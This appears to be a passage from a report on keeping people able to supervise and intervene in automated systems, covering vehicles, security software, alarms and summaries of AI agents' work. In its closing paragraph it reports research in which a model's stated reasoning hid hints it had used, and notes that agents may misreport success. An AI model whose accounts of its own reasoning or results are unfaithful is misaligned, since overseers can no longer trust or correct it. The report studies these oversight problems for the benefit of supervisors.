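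Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. She was the only person to face criminal charges for a failure that the company had made more likely, but she had enough control to prevent the death. Douer and Meyer's measure does not settle the question either, because it averages over everything a system does. She had little effect on the car's behaviour during nearly all of those 73 loops, so her measured share of responsibility would be low even though a life depended on her in the one emergency.

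An older model, which Douer and Meyer describe, applies to a single event instead. A person's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to decide the outcome. If braking in time would have saved Herzberg, $k$ is zero and Vasquez was fully responsible. If the simulations are right, so was whoever switched off Volvo's braking. One person's full responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, which is a good reason not to treat Vasquez's conviction as settling Uber's responsibility.

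The Uber operator failed to act because she was not looking, not because she feared blame. If anything, the case shows that a threat of punishment does little to keep people attentive when nobody enforces it. Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone, and had dismissed nine and retrained nine others in the previous eleven months. The prosecution may have affected other operators, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made them watch more closely, stop the car more often, or leave the job.

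### Protecting people who intervene

A company can try to correct a high threshold by punishing missed faults more severely. In the survey example, the blame for a missed fault would have to rise from 7 to 57 to bring the threshold from 30% back to 5%. Cutting the blame for a needless intervention from 3 to about 0.4 has the same effect. Removing that blame completely would, in theory, lower the threshold too far, to zero, and the operator would surface the vehicle at the slightest doubt. In practice, he would probably still want to finish the map, which would give him a reason to wait.

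Airlines use this approach in no-fault go-around policies, which promise not to discipline pilots for abandoning a landing. The policies make sense, but many airlines already had them when the Flight Safety Foundation reported that pilots went around after only 3% of unstable approaches. A promise can't do much if pilots don't believe it or if they continue the approach for other reasons. The 3% figure doesn't compare airlines with and without the policies, so it can't show what pilots would do without them.

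Stop-work authority gives every worker the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, gave its workers this right. A few weeks before the rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, consultants interviewed its crew about safety. According to the New York Times, only about half felt that they could report actions leading to a risky situation without reprisal. This is one of the few cases in which someone measured workers' fear before an accident. It shows that workers can have a formal right to intervene and still expect reprisals for speaking up, though it doesn't show that fear stopped anyone from halting the work that night.

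The evidence that protection from punishment increases reporting is stronger. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers almost certainly hadn't become that much more careless, so fear of the consequences must have kept many of them silent before. But these reports were made after an event, and a controller who reports more mistakes does not necessarily step in sooner to prevent one.

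Uber made several of these changes after the Tempe crash. It allowed any employee to report a concern and ask for testing to stop. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB thought the second person and the camera began to address the problem of oversight. These two changes would probably have helped Vasquez more than a right to stop the test, because she first had to notice that something was wrong.

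The usual objection to such protection is that it weakens accountability. If nobody is punished for a mistake, people may become careless, and victims may feel that nobody has answered for the harm. Skitka and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the first worry, since people supervised automation better when they had to justify their performance. MIT Sloan Management Review draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between legal and moral responsibility, which others enforce through compensation and punishment, and a person's own sense of responsibility for what might happen. Less punishment doesn't have to weaken that sense, particularly if supervisors still have to explain their decisions.

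Existing schemes also limit what they protect. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system can spare pilots a penalty for an unintentional violation, but it does not cover crimes or accidents. A company could set similar limits for people who supervise machines. It could promise never to punish an operator for stopping a test car in good faith, even when the road turns out to be clear, but still hold her accountable for not watching the road.

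## Which changes to the task keep people able to intervene?

Protecting supervisors from blame doesn't help if they haven't noticed a fault or have no time to stop it. On slow systems, designers can give people regular practice at the controls and more signals to detect. On fast systems, designers have to make the system wait, stop it automatically, or have people decide in advance what it may do. Each change has drawbacks, and researchers have tested several only in short experiments.

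### Taking back the controls

Designers of a slow system can hand the automated task back to its supervisor for a few minutes. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for three half-hour sessions, while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. One group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants who had been catching too few faults took over. Both groups then caught more of the faults the automation missed than participants who never took over.

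During the first 40 minutes of an earlier experiment with the same design, the 18 participants caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed, according to Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993). After the manual period, the average for the two groups rose to about 62%. Experienced pilots also improved, from a higher starting level. The benefit faded with time, but in a further experiment, a second manual period 20 minutes after the first ended helped sustain it.

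Working manually may have helped participants remember what a fault looks like. They may also have learned that faults were common, since they now had to deal with all of them, and so become more likely to report one. If the survey operator steered by hand, he would also find the flooding vehicle harder to keep level.

However, Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, found no lasting benefit from five-minute periods of manual control separated by about 20 minutes of automation. Participants caught more faults, and caught them sooner, only during those manual periods. Five minutes may be too short. The study had just nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

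Frequent switching between manual and automatic control can itself worsen performance. Morrison describes an experiment in which participants switched a steering task between the two 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes, and those who switched more did worse. Participants chose the timing in half of the sessions, so some may have switched because they were struggling. Switching seemed to do less harm when they chose the timing than when the computer did. The National Academies likewise report that people can prepare better for changes they make themselves, but may be too busy to make them.

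Some designers let the computer decide when to switch a task between itself and the operator, based on measurements of the operator's performance or body. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, found that such switching could reduce errors, but one version triggered by heart rate led to nearly 114% more errors than the others. Switching on a fixed timetable is cruder but easier to trust. It still requires a task that a person can do by hand, which rules out much of what fast systems do.

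### Adding targets that aren't real

Airports use software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn that an image was a test as soon as they report it, and they also learn when they have missed one. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see far more weapons than they would in passengers' bags alone.

Adding artificial faults should help because people become reluctant to report things that rarely occur. In the earlier example, ten of every thousand wobbles in the survey vehicle's depth reading came from faults, and an operator with the best criterion for that rate caught 49% of them. Suppose software adds 100 artificial faults, so that 110 of 1,100 wobbles, or 10%, are faults. If the operator can't tell the artificial ones apart and adjusts to the new rate, his criterion falls from 3.03 to 2.23. He then catches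 78% of the real faults, but raises about 13 false alarms instead of one.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect of rarity in people searching cluttered images. In their 2005 study, volunteers missed about 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of images, compared with 7% of targets that appeared in half of them. Two years later, the team reported that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people less reluctant to report targets when they became rare again. A company might therefore not need to insert tests all day.

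One obvious objection to invented work is that it annoys people and may distract them from the real signal. An operator who is busy with a test can miss a fault, or mistake a fault for another test. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers in Boston asked the military for help with a hijacked aircraft, the person who answered asked whether it was "real-world or exercise", because a large exercise was due that day. A general told the 9/11 Commission that adjusting from the exercise to the real event took about 30 seconds. The commission concluded that the extra staff on duty for the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response. That is reassuring for air defence, but a driver with seven seconds to respond wouldn't have time to ask whether an alarm was real.

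Tests also have to resemble the failures that matter. If every test is a fluctuation in the depth reading, the operator will learn to watch the one display that doesn't show flooding.

### Breaks, other work and reminders

A shorter watch gives attention less time to decline. European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. The evidence for much briefer breaks is mixed. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported in 2011 that people who briefly switched to another task twice during a long watch showed no decline. William Helton and Paul Russell then tested brief breaks and doubted the benefit.

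With 20 minutes on and ten off, an airport needs three people for every two screens. Rotation also adds handovers, and people can lose information at each one. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had left it without a safety valve. The explosion and fire killed 167 people. On the survey ship, a slow trend could span a handover, so that neither operator sees enough of it to worry unless the first leaves the second a good summary.

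Another option is to let people do other things while they supervise. Paul Atchley and Mark Chan found in 2011 that drivers on a monotonous simulated road kept in lane better when they were given a word task late in the drive. Those drivers were still steering, however. When people only monitor the automation, other work can draw their attention away from it, as happened in Parasuraman's 1993 complacency experiment. Permitted work is safest when it is easy to drop and the system can interrupt it. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping require a car to switch off entertainment on its built-in screens when it asks the driver to take over.

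A camera can detect when someone looks away and alert them, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash, but not whether they understand what they see. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, some drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. People may also object to constant filming, particularly if managers use the footage to discipline them.

Alerts have a different weakness because they depend on a sensor to detect the fault. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of faults and sounds in 1% of normal checks. If one check in a thousand coincides with a fault, only about 9% of the alarms are real. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false. Designers usually accept false alarms to avoid missing faults, and operators sensibly relax when such a system is silent and doubt it when it sounds. An alarm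 for flooding would still help the survey operator more than another reminder to check the depth reading.

### Making a fast system wait

A fast system can show operators what it is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) argue from research on agency that this could restore an appropriate sense of control and make people more willing to accept the system's actions. This preview fits Wegner's theory because the operator now thinks of the action before it happens.

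An advance message adds control only if it comes early enough and the operator can cancel the action. If the analyst's software announced two seconds ahead that it would isolate a computer, she would be less surprised but still unable to stop it. With a minute's notice, she could check one computer, but not forty. Each message also gives her more to read, so announcing every action can make a backlog worse.

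With a hold, the system does nothing until the supervisor agrees or a set time runs out. Brian Strom and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in 2010. Their software almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that dangerously strengthens its effect. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases with the block and 14% without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

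So a hold works and can do harm, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the person does with the time. Let $q$ be the share of actions that are wrong, $c$ the chance that the supervisor catches a wrong one, $H$ the harm she then prevents, and $D$ the cost of delaying one action. If we ignore the cost of her time and of good actions she stops by mistake, the hold pays when

$$q \times c \times H > D$$

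Suppose 1% of actions are wrong and each wrong one does $10,000 of damage. A supervisor who catches half of the wrong actions saves an average of $50 per action. If she catches only 13.6%, the share of testers in Anthropic's study who refused a dangerous command, she saves $13.60. At 5%, the study's rate after 50 or more requests, she saves $5. If delaying each action for her review costs $20, the delay is worthwhile only at the first of these rates.

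Medicine offers older evidence that approvals become routine. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, which adds to the problem because doctors who are usually right to dismiss alerts get used to dismissing them.

This is a good argument for holding very few actions. If the system stops only before an irreversible action, $H$ is large, and the supervisor gets few enough requests to read each one. The analyst's software could isolate computers at once and hold only the erasures.

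### Halts, speed limits and limits set in advance

Stock exchanges have long used automatic halts. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening. Much shorter halts can also work. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading in a major futures contract paused automatically for five seconds. According to the official investigation, selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices soon began to recover. Hardly anyone could have worked out the cause in five seconds, so the halt probably helped by giving buyers time to return rather than by giving people time to judge the situation.

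A trading halt can also cause the rush to sell that it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the market closed.

A speed limit keeps the software from acting faster than a person can check. The analyst needs a minute to check each isolated computer, and she has to reconnect any wrongly isolated one within ten minutes. If the software must pause whenever ten isolated computers are waiting to be checked, she can check them all in time. But if all forty computers are infected, the last will stay connected for half an hour, so she keeps control of the software but may fail to contain the intruder. A compromise is to let the software exceed the limit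 when the evidence is very strong, but someone has to define "very strong" beforehand.

Setting limits before a system acts is meant to let people exercise their judgement ahead of time. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that the designers of cyber defences define which actions the software may take, when it must bring in a person, and what records it must keep. Their paper is a policy argument and does not test the proposal.

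The National Academies describe a related method in which an operator chooses from a "playbook" of preset behaviours. In experiments, this reduced workload, even in conditions that the plays didn't fit. But the committee worries that people who give such general instructions may be less aware of what is happening and less likely to notice when they should intervene.

When a system acts within milliseconds, people can often control it only by setting limits in advance, but nobody can foresee every situation. The analyst's rule was such a limit, and it did not specify how many computers the software could isolate. Testing the rule on past incidents would have been an easy way to discover that omission.

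### A real share of the work

Whether a system acts too slowly or too quickly, designers can leave people part of the task to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) calls turning active controllers into passive monitors a problematic choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

Giving people a share in carrying out the actions may keep them able to take over, even if it looks inefficient on an ordinary day. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people worked with various levels of automation, some of which failed. While the automation worked, people benefited most when it carried out the actions. After a failure, however, those who had taken no part in carrying out the actions recovered worse.

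According to the National Academies, people who share a task with automation are more aware of the situation than people who watch full automation, but usually not aware enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. The Academies also cite research by David Kaber and Mica Endsley suggesting that the level of automation mainly affects awareness, while the time spent under manual control mainly affects workload. A designer who wants to improve both awareness and workload may therefore have to adjust the level of automation and the time spent under manual control.

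The right division of work between person and machine can change during a shift. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, with the machine taking on more work in busy periods and giving it back in quiet ones. This suits someone who supervises AI agents and alternates between waiting idly and facing a backlog. But the machine has to take work away at the busiest moment, when losing track of it would do the most harm.

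### Showing reasons and asking for a decision

Knowing the reason for a proposal helps people judge it, up to a point. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided a simulated army convoy with help from a program called RoboLeader. RoboLeader suggested a detour when there might be danger ahead, and participants accepted or rejected it. Messages from a commander told them whether the danger was real. Six of the 18 suggestions were wrong.

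| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| The suggestion alone | 3.25 |
| The suggestion and the reason for it | 1.14 |
| The suggestion, the reason, and the age of the information | 2.65 |

Giving participants the reason cut the errors by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. It isn't obvious whether a four-hour-old fog report should make a detour more or less attractive, and participants who couldn't tell may have left the decision to RoboLeader.

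When participants in a second experiment also had information about the proposed detour, RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to how often they accepted bad advice. Wright and colleagues count such acceptances as complacency, although some may have been honest mistakes. The simulation paused while people decided, so the study shows that reasons can help a person who has time to read them. The National Academies add that transparency is useful only once someone is paying attention to the system, which limits how much it can help the survey operator.

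*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* links explanations of a system's decisions to better performance, a stronger sense of agency and greater confidence. Performance matters most of the three, because confidence and a feeling of control, though welcome when the system is right, could make a person slower to question its mistakes.

Didion and colleagues recommend designs that prompt people to reflect on their responsibility, because their participants showed no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome of an instruction. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar designs in 2021. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed bad advice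 less often than people who got the advice and an explanation immediately, but they liked the designs less. The designs most helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

A company that picks its software by user satisfaction would probably remove friction such as making people decide before they see the system's advice. That step also takes time, which is reasonable for a doctor with one difficult case but unworkable for a reviewer with forty proposals an hour.

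### Controls that only feel real

Some changes make people feel more in control without giving them any means of control. The flash in Nakashima and Kumada's experiment did this, and Ueda and colleagues' participants kept their sense of control while the computer was removing 90% of their errors. In a 2018 study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings for adjusting it, whether the settings worked or acted at random. When the feed wasn't what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings didn't work.

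A false sense of control is harmless enough in a news feed. In a control room, a stop button that acts too late would reassure the operator and satisfy an inspector, but the operator would take the blame for an accident she couldn't have prevented. When people report feeling more in control, that is therefore not evidence that a measure has succeeded.

A company can test whether supervisors are able to intervene by staging realistic failures, without warning and at the system's normal speed, and comparing the damage when supervisors can use the control with the damage when they can't. If there is no difference, either the control has no real effect or its users need a different kind of help. Few of the experiments described here made that comparison, so the evidence ratings below are rough.

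| Measure | Tempo | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short periods of manual control | Slow | Good in simulators for ten-minute periods; Jones found no lasting benefit from five | Disruption from switching; the task must be possible by hand |
| Artificial targets | Slow | Good that rarity causes misses; weaker for preventing real accidents | Annoyance, false alarms, and confusion of tests with real events |
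| Shorter watches and rotation | Slow | Good for long breaks, mixed for very short ones | More staff and more handovers |
| Permitted secondary tasks | Slow | Mixed | Attention may not return in time |
| Attention monitoring and alerts | Slow | Reminders redirect the eyes but don't ensure action | Surveillance and false alarms |
| Showing intentions in advance | Fast | Plausible; adds control only if there is time to cancel | More to read |
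| Holds before irreversible actions | Fast | One strong medical trial; approvals can become routine | Delay, sometimes harmful |
| Halts and speed limits | Fast | Mixed record in financial markets | Lost speed, and a rush to act before a halt |
| Limits set in advance | Fast | Mostly argument; preset plays reduce workload | Unforeseen situations |
| A real share of the work | Both | Moderate; seldom enough alone | Less efficient when all goes well |
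| Showing the system's reasons | Both, if there is time to read | Mixed; Wright and colleagues found that extra detail can undo the benefit | Reading time and misplaced confidence |
| Friction that prompts a decision | Both, if there is time to think | One good experiment on everyday choices | Slower work that people dislike |

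## Can a report told in compressed time restore understanding and control?

A supervisor who couldn't watch or follow everything a system did can try to catch up afterwards from a report. The report can summarize hours of routine in one sentence and describe a one-second event in detail. There is good evidence that a clear record of changes helps people find out what they missed, and some evidence that it helps them act sooner and make better decisions. It is unknown whether it also restores their sense of agency, and no report can restore actual control over something already irreversible.

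### The time events take and the time it takes to tell them

In *Narrative Discourse* (1972), the French literary theorist Gérard Genette compared how long the events of a story last with how much text the writer gives them. He described four speeds. A scene takes about as long to tell as the events took, as in dialogue. A summary takes less time than the events, and an ellipsis skips them. In a pause, events stop while the narrator describes something. The American critic Seymour Chatman later added the stretch, which takes longer to tell than the events took, like slow motion in a film.

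Narrative time is the time it takes to tell or read about events. If a nine-hour survey takes three minutes to tell, the ratio of event time to narrative time is 180 to 1. If a four-second burst of automated actions takes forty seconds to replay, the ratio is 1 to 10. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the account of the survey can be roughly 720 words long and the account of the burst 160.

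Playing the whole survey back at 180 times its speed would waste most of the three minutes. Suppose water began seeping into the vehicle forty minutes before the end. Those forty minutes would pass in 13 seconds, and the depth reading would hardly move. A useful report varies its speed:

| Part of the survey | Time it took | Time to tell it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine mapping | 8 hours 20 minutes | 20 seconds | 1,500 to 1 |
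| The leak | 40 minutes | 140 seconds | About 17 to 1 |
| The decision still open to the operator | None | 20 seconds | A pause |
| Whole survey | 9 hours | 3 minutes | 180 to 1 |

The same applies to a fast system. Suppose the analyst's software detects a stolen password. In four seconds, it locks the account, ends three sessions, isolates two computers, blocks an outside address and disconnects a backup server. A forty-second replay that divided its time evenly would give each of these eight actions five seconds. A better replay would cover the first seven in fifteen seconds and spend the other twenty-five on the backup server, because she can still reconnect it before that night's backup.

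A slow-motion report works only if the bursts are rare. If the software acted like this every thirty seconds, the analyst would fall further behind with every report, because each one takes forty seconds to read.

### Building a report from a log

The software that writes the report first has to split the log into episodes. Starting a new episode when the system's task, plan or condition changes makes more sense than starting one every ten minutes. Fixed intervals are easy to apply, but they could cut the leak into four pieces that each look harmless.

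The report then keeps the episodes that changed the plan or the risk. One way to find them is to compare what happened with what the operators expected. For example, the survey vehicle was at the expected depth, but its fins were at an unexpected angle. The report can also include options that the system considered and dropped, if dropping them changed the result.

Next, the software links causes to effects and separates what the log records from what the software has inferred. *GenMem* (2026) gives similar instructions to a language model that condenses AI agents' logs. The model must name the steps that most affected the answer, give evidence for them, and invent nothing. If the log contains only a final answer, the model must label it as weak evidence instead of making up a procedure. These summaries are for other agents to reuse, but the same rules would suit summaries for people.

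The report should also show when a person could have acted and when one still can. The survey operator could have surfaced the vehicle at any time that day by pressing a button, but he had no reason to until its fins left their normal range. If the report left that out, he would look careless for not surfacing a vehicle that was working normally.

Finally, each statement needs a link to the log lines behind it, so that a reader who doubts an explanation can check it.

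The invented example below shows a short report of this kind, written at 15:00, beside the log lines it replaces. The report begins with the decision because the operator may not have time to read to the end.

| Log | Report |
|---|---|
| No entry | Decide now whether to surface the vehicle. The button still works. At the present rate, the fins will reach their limit of 16° at about 15:20. |
| 14:20 depth 61.8 m OK, fins 1.2° OK; 14:28 depth 61.9 m OK, fins 3.1° OK; 14:44 depth 61.8 m OK, fins 7.1° OK; 14:58 depth 61.8 m OK, fins 10.6° OK | Since 14:20, the fins have tilted further and further to hold the same depth. They passed their normal maximum of 3° at 14:28, the first sign of trouble. Possible causes: water in a compartment, or a faulty fin sensor. |
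| 14:52 line 17 cancelled, battery margin low | At 14:52, the vehicle cancelled a survey line to save power. Probable cause: extra drag from the tilted fins. |
| 06:00 to 14:20: lines 1 to 16 complete, all readings OK | Before 14:20, the vehicle completed 16 survey lines with no sign of a fault. |

Every reading in this log is labeled "OK", so software that looked only for warnings would have reported an uneventful nine hours, apart from one cancelled line.

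### Replays and lists of changes

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared a fast replay with a plain list of changes as ways to catch up after an interruption. Thirty-five people watched a simulated airspace with about fifty aircraft and reported important changes, such as an unknown aircraft suddenly descending or coming within 25 miles of their ship. Each of the three fifteen-minute scenarios had about 36 such changes and five interruptions, during which the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

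Some participants had only the current map and data about each aircraft. Others could also replay what they had missed at twenty times normal speed. Another group had a table that listed each change, when it happened and which aircraft it involved. Selecting a row highlighted that aircraft on the map.

People with the table reported changes 57% faster than people with only the map, and they missed none. People with the replay were slower than people with only the map. They took 32 seconds for each change that happened during an interruption, compared with 10 seconds for people with the table, and they reported only half of these changes. They still kept using the replay, more than thirty times in every scenario, although there were only five interruptions.

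At twenty times normal speed, a replay of a two-minute gap lasts six seconds and shows five or six important changes among fifty moving aircraft. The replay shortens everything equally, so people still have to find the changes themselves, and watching it delays them. The table shows only the changes.

Knowing that something has changed isn't enough. A further group saw a red marker on each aircraft that had changed, but no description of the change. They missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, apparently because they had to guess what had happened.

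The table had a large advantage, however, because its software detected every change the experimenters had defined as important, and each row contained the answer participants had to give. A real supervisor also has to deal with changes nobody thought to define. The results are therefore better evidence against plain replay than for any particular list.

St. John and colleagues asked people only to report changes. Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, measured how people responded to changes. Twenty-four participants commanded a simulated team whose drones looked for threats along a convoy's route. They could stop the convoy, change its route, reassign a drone, ask for outside surveillance, or warn that a planned strike on a threat would come too late. Twice in each session, they had to leave this task to work on a map puzzle for two minutes,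 then return to a situation that needed a decision.

Each participant did one session with an event timeline and one without. The timeline covered the previous ten minutes and the next five, with icons for attacks on the convoy, destroyed drones, late strikes and changes in communications. Selecting an attack on the convoy showed its location on the map. Participants took an average of 9.8 seconds to return to the task with the timeline and 28.0 seconds without it. They also made better decisions with it, both when only one response made sense and when they had to find the best of several. Sasangohar gave the lowest score to people who had done nothing after 50 seconds, so the scores are evidence about intervention as well as understanding.

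*Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) also reports that people recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with an event timeline in a simulated drone mission. It probably describes the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The older part of the history may have contributed little. Participants told Sasangohar that they rarely used it and cared mostly about the immediate situation. They particularly liked a display of upcoming threats and strikes, which they had in both sessions. He then built a version with only two minutes of history and put it on the main map. Fourteen people recovered about as quickly with this version as with the original timeline, although a real difference could go undetected in so small a group. Someone returning to a live system may need to know what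 is about to go wrong more than what happened over the whole shift.

### Accounts of what robots and spacecraft did

In 2016, Stephanie Rosenthal, Sai Selvaraj and Manuela Veloso developed a way for a robot to describe in words a route it had taken through a building. Their method divides the route into segments and produces a sentence for each. The user can choose how technical the account is, which part of the route it covers and how much detail it contains. For example, an engineer might want coordinates and timings for one corridor, while a visitor might want a single sentence about the whole trip. They demonstrated the method on a real robot but didn't test whether the accounts help anyone supervise it.

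In follow-up work the same year, Vittorio Perera and colleagues collected 2,400 examples of how people might ask for such an account and used them to train the software to recognize how much detail a person wanted. A supervisor can then start with a short version and ask for more.

A robot that runs for months produces far more history than a language model can read at once. In 2024, Leonard Bärmann and colleagues proposed storing this history as a tree, with detailed records at the bottom and summaries of longer and longer periods above them. To answer a question, a language model opens only the branches it needs. In 2023, Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song had used layered summaries to help a language model explain why a robot had failed at a household task and plan a correction. Both projects tested what the software could work out from the summaries, not how well a person could use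 them to supervise a robot.

*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) did involve people who might use such reports in their work. In the study, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, six people, two of them from the research team, played scientists and engineers over three days on an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. They planned for the spacecraft to photograph a newly discovered plume on Triton only if it found that the plume still existed. The spacecraft photographed the plume, but then its camera reset, and it captured only the less important of its other targets.

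The participants had to work out what had happened from the data the spacecraft sent back. They compared its actions with several sets of predictions they had made beforehand. One engineer said that if some data were missing, the predictions could suggest which plan the spacecraft had chosen. Participants relied mostly on a timeline and less on a diagram that linked the tasks.

Castano and colleagues report that participants generally completed their tasks, but the study did not compare the tools with existing ones, and the tools were mock-ups that a staff member operated at the participants' request. The study is useful mainly as an example of what control can mean when a report arrives late. A radio signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, so nobody could have intervened in time to save the missed photograph, but the team could still change the plan for the next flyby.

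### Reviewing the work of AI agents

People can take longer to review an agent's work than the agent took to do it. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents almost every day. One typically ran agents for 5 to 30 minutes and then spent 30 minutes to an hour making sense of the results. Another left them running for 4 to more than 19 hours and then needed at least two hours to review the results.

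Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which presents a finished run as a tree. Its branches show what the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out, and each step has a card with the agent's recorded reason and a link to the work it produced. Fourteen researchers each had 20 minutes to review a run in Atlas and another 20 to review a different run in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. The runs had taken an average of 84 minutes.

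Participants rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The chat window contained the same abandoned options, but participants often couldn't find them. With Atlas, all 14 felt more confident about what to do next, and some planned to return to an idea the agent had dropped. This could give people back some influence over the research, since they are no longer limited to the direction the agent chose. But these are participants' own ratings, so they don't measure whether people understood the decisions correctly or chose better next steps.

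*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight participants answered questions about what agents had done, how long each activity had taken and which files the agents had produced. Participants took 90 seconds per question with an interface that separated different kinds of action and laid them out on a timeline, compared with 145 seconds with the agent's standard interface. They got 93% of answers right with the timeline and 80% with the standard interface, although one very low score in the standard interface accounts for part of that gap. The software also lets people redirect an agent while it works, but Zhao and colleagues left testing that for later.

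Finding a fact in a log is easier than recognising a mistake. In three studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. People who were shown the usual long list of steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

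Anyone who designs reports should take this warning seriously, because a clear account can save time and still make people feel sure of a wrong answer. *Looks Fine to Me* also recommends helping people recognise when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. For the survey vehicle, the report should make clear that a steady depth reading doesn't rule out a leak.

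### Understanding, action and the feeling of control

Sasangohar measured people's decisions, but none of these studies measured the sense of agency or compared a written story with a list of the same events. A report comes after the action, so it can't change how the action felt at the time. Research on agency suggests that it could change the judgement of agency, which people base partly on context and beliefs. If the analyst reads "Your rule isolated forty computers", she may be more likely to see the isolations as her doing than if she reads "The software isolated forty computers". Both sentences are true, and neither affects how much control she had. A company could therefore word its reports to make supervisors feel responsible for events they couldn't have stopped.

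A report could make judgement more accurate by separating the supervisor's choices from the system's. It could also direct the analyst's attention to the control she has left by showing which of the forty computers she can still reconnect.

### When a clear story is wrong

People tend to assume that when one event follows another, the first caused the second, so a story can make unrelated events seem connected. In the survey example, the vehicle cancelled a line after its fins tilted. Extra drag from the fins is a likely reason, but an ageing battery could also explain it. If the report gave drag as the cause without the word "probable", the operator would have no reason to check the battery.

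*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) shows how such an error can arise. It describes software that explains in plain sentences what uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles are doing. A separate model uses five pieces of status information to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out. The software bases its explanation on this prediction rather than reading the reasons directly from the vehicle's controller.

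The model identified behaviours correctly about 90% of the time in simulations and 99% in a trial with two real boats, though the trial didn't include one of the six behaviours. Gavriilidis and colleagues give four example explanations from one mission. One is false because a misleading status value caused the model to misidentify what the vessel was doing after a survey had started. The software composes all its sentences in the same way, so an operator would have had little chance of spotting the false one from its wording. The researchers left a formal test with users for later.

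Stories also make past events look more predictable than they were. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had read how it ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. A manager who reads about the leak may likewise think that a slight tilt at 14:20 should have alerted the operator. The report can reduce this risk, but probably not remove it, by showing what the operator's screen displayed at each point.

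A report can also omit the one detail that matters. Suppose an operator who reads the full log finds 60 of every 100 faults. A report includes 90 of them, and he notices every fault it includes, so he now finds 90. But if he stops reading the log, he misses the other ten, about six of which he would previously have found. Those ten are likely to be unusual faults that the software doesn't recognise, which are the ones a company most needs a person to find. Having him read a few randomly chosen stretches of the log that the report skipped would partly remedy this.

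The problem is worse when the system writes its own report, because the supervisor, like the Patriot crew in Iraq, has little independent information to check it against. An agent that misunderstood its task may report success in good faith. Its stated reasons may also leave out what influenced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may differ, but a supervisor can't assume that a plausible reason is the real one.

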